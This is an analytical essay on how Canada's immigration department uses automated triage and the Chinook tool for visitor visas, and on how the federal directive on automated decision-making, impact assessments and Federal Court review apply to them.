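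Suppose a retired teacher in Pune, India, wants to visit her son in Toronto, as she did four years ago. The software checks her application against rules that IRCC developed from officers' experience and data analysis. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) lists, as an example of non-complex cases, certain people who were approved to visit in the past ten years. If the software classes her application as routine, it approves her eligibility, which means she meets the conditions for a visit, such as having enough money and a reason to go home. An officer then checks whether she is admissible, or whether something such as a criminal record bars her from Canada, and makes the final decision.

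An application from a 24-year-old in Nairobi who has never travelled abroad may not count as routine. If it doesn't, the software assigns it to an officer based on its complexity, and the officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility. According to a government answer to Parliament on openparliament.ca, only an officer can refuse the application. IRCC maintains that the system never recommends a refusal.

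The workflow still reveals part of the software's result, because an officer who has to assess eligibility herself can infer that the software did not approve it, even if IRCC hides the complexity category from her. IRCC could weaken this inference by sending officers some routine applications without showing that the software had approved them. *Executive Summaries* (2024), from the Canadian law firm BCF, raises the question of whether sorting by complexity is itself a form of recommendation.

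#### What the assessment requires

IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, places the triage at Level II. The 2023 text of the directive allows software to make decisions alone at that level. The promise that only officers refuse visas therefore goes beyond the directive's human-involvement rule for Level II. IRCC could drop the promise without breaching that rule, though other law might prevent it from doing so.

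IRCC published the assessment on 21 January 2022, according to the Open Government Portal, three days before it announced the expansion. Canada's National Research Council wrote the accompanying peer review in 2018, a year before the directive took effect, and IRCC acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The pilot also began in 2018, with applicants from China, so the review is very unlikely to have tested how the software treats applicants from the rest of the world.

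The Level II duty to explain refusals should help the man in Nairobi most, because the explanation must cover the software's role and the main factors in the decision. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) compared the official assessment with applicants' discussions on Reddit and found that applicants tried to work out the reasons for decisions by comparing cases. People who post there may be more confused or dissatisfied than most, so this does not show how common the problem is. But it suggests that publishing an assessment is not enough to make decisions understandable to applicants.

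### When software may only approve

Limiting automation to favourable findings has the advantage of putting most of the risk of error on the government that chose the software. If the software wrongly approves someone's eligibility, Canada may admit a visitor who overstays. If it fails to approve an eligible applicant, an officer assesses the application, as officers did before the software was introduced.

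According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software gives final approval for some electronic travel authorisations, and did so for some people under a temporary scheme for Ukrainians. ETIAS will similarly approve applicants automatically if it finds no hits.

But people whom the software does not approve may be worse off, because they may wait longer or face a more suspicious officer. Whether they wait longer depends on what IRCC does with the time it saves. Suppose 1,000 people apply, each eligibility assessment takes an officer ten minutes, and the software approves 400 of them. Officers save about 67 hours. If they use those hours for the other 600 applications, each gets almost 17 minutes, and the man in Nairobi benefits too. If IRCC moves the officers elsewhere or has them finish the routine applications first, he may wait as long as before or longer.

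In its 2022 briefing, IRCC credits the analytics with shortening processing times, but the average wait can fall even if some applicants wait longer. If 400 of 1,000 applicants were routine cases whose wait fell from 30 days to 10, and everyone else's wait rose from 30 days to 35, the average would still drop to 25. Das and Tamura argue that official impact assessments do not adequately capture the harm of waiting. Someone whose visa arrives a week after a parent's funeral has been harmed by the delay but has no refusal to challenge.

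It is harder to measure whether officers have become more suspicious. Suppose officers used to refuse 300 of the 1,000 applicants, and the software now approves 400 whom they would have accepted anyway. Officers then refuse 300 of the remaining 600, so their refusal rate rises from 30 to 50 per cent although nobody has become stricter. A higher refusal rate therefore does not prove bias, but it could cause bias, because an officer who refuses half of the applicants may start to expect a reason for refusal. In face-matching experiments, people tended to answer "match" more often when mismatches were rare, and visa officers might adjust their expectations similarly.

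IRCC could test this by taking applications that the software had not approved and randomly mixing half of them with routine ones, hiding the software's result from officers throughout. If officers refused fewer of these than of the half they reviewed in the usual way, the sorting itself would be harming applicants. Comparing waiting times for the two halves would show whether sorting also causes delay.

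Even a fair officer can't correct unequal access to the fast route. If officers wrongly refused many young Kenyans in the past, fewer Kenyans today have the earlier approval that can get an application classed as routine. ETIAS has a related weakness, since its past refusals can be used as evidence for new risk rules.

### Chinook and the limits of "not AI"

Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that displays data from IRCC's case system in a more convenient form, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022). It does not approve or sort applicants. Officers have used it since 2018. IRCC reported in a 2024 briefing that a sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found that Chinook increased efficiency by 18 to 30 per cent.

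Immigration lawyers worry that officers rely on the condensed information and use standard refusal templates that ignore the applicant's evidence, according to Das and Tamura's study. As with the Home Office's IPIC tool, the screen layout could affect how carefully an officer reads the file. The efficiency figure does not show whether officers read less carefully. Part of the gain came from avoiding delays caused by slow connections, which does not harm applicants, but officers may also have spent less time reading.

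IRCC's main defence, that Chinook uses no AI and makes no decisions, does not put the tool outside the directive, which also covers ordinary software and tools that only assist an officer. The government's guide specifically includes tools that present information from multiple sources to an officer or summarise client information for an eligibility decision. IRCC can reply that Chinook merely rearranges data from one system without assisting anyone's judgement. That fairly describes a plain table, but it is less convincing for the indicators that alert officers to trends, which IRCC mentions in its 2023 briefing on Chinook.

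IRCC has a better argument based on Chinook's age, since the directive exempts systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly changes them. But IRCC agreed to assess Chinook after a parliamentary committee recommended it. In 2023 it expected to finish the assessment that autumn, but the work was still under way in February 2024, and IRCC's public table still listed the assessment of its spreadsheet tool as "in progress" in June 2026.

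The same table lists several other triage tools, including one for study permits, as not needing an assessment, because they only assign applications to officers and do not recommend or make decisions. But the guide exempts triage only if it follows legislated rules that require no judgement, such as sorting by age. The study-permit tool uses rules developed by officers, so IRCC's reading looks too narrow unless the tool is old enough to be exempt.

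### What the Federal Court reviews

A person refused a Canadian visitor visa has no ordinary right of appeal, but can ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review. Under *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada's leading 2019 judgment on such reviews, the judge normally asks whether the decision is reasonable in light of the evidence and the officer's reasons. Procedural fairness is a separate question. The judge does not decide whether the applicant deserves a visa, so if the applicant wins, another officer usually decides the application again.

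In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that the use of Chinook software made the process unfair and the decision unreasonable. The Federal Court rejected both arguments. It found that an officer had made the decision, although software had assembled some of the input, and held that a decision must be judged on whether it is reasonable, regardless of any use of AI.

This approach protects applicants against poor reasons from any source. In *Patel* (2020), a study-permit case, the same court held that a visa officer's reasons can be short but must respond to the evidence, even when the officer has a heavy workload. If an officer pastes in a template about weak family ties and ignores proof that the applicant has a husband and two children at home, a court can overturn the refusal without knowing anything about Chinook.

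The court's approach is weaker against influences that do not appear in the officer's reasons. A judge who reads one file cannot see how long the officer looked at it, or whether officers who use the spreadsheet overlook a certain kind of document more often than officers who read the full file. An impact assessment and regular monitoring could reveal such a pattern, so the court's approach makes the missing assessment of Chinook more important. Few applicants will go to court, because a lawsuit can cost more than the trip, and many will apply again instead.

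### Security systems and enforcement

National-security systems are outside the directive. In its guide, the government nevertheless asks departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow every requirement that would not harm national security, and notes that they can sometimes publish an impact assessment without revealing secrets. This is a more sensible approach than the EU Act's complete exclusion, because a department has to justify each omission separately. But a border agency can ignore the advice without breaking any rule.

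Departments can also seek exceptions for ordinary systems. The senior official responsible for the project and the department's chief information officer must approve the request, which then goes to a government-wide review board. In the United States, by contrast, an agency's own Chief AI Officer grants waivers.

The Treasury Board can impose any measure it considers appropriate under Canada's law on financial administration when a department violates the directive. In practice, ministers would have to penalise part of their own government. The draft for the 2025 revision proposed that the secretariat monitor departments and that each department, before using a system, submit a summary of how it meets the requirements. These steps could uncover a missing assessment earlier, but they give applicants no way to demand one. Mabkhout points out in *Directive*, a legal article that uses this rule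 as its main example, that government directives are not truly legally binding.

A public register of federal AI systems, launched in November 2025, makes it easier to find out which ones departments use. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries and concluded that the register describes the systems' technical functions but obscures the discretion and training of the people who operate them. They call the result "visibility without contestability". A refused applicant who finds a visa tool in the register still has to challenge the officer's decision in the Federal Court. In *Haghshenas*, that court treated the use of software as irrelevant.
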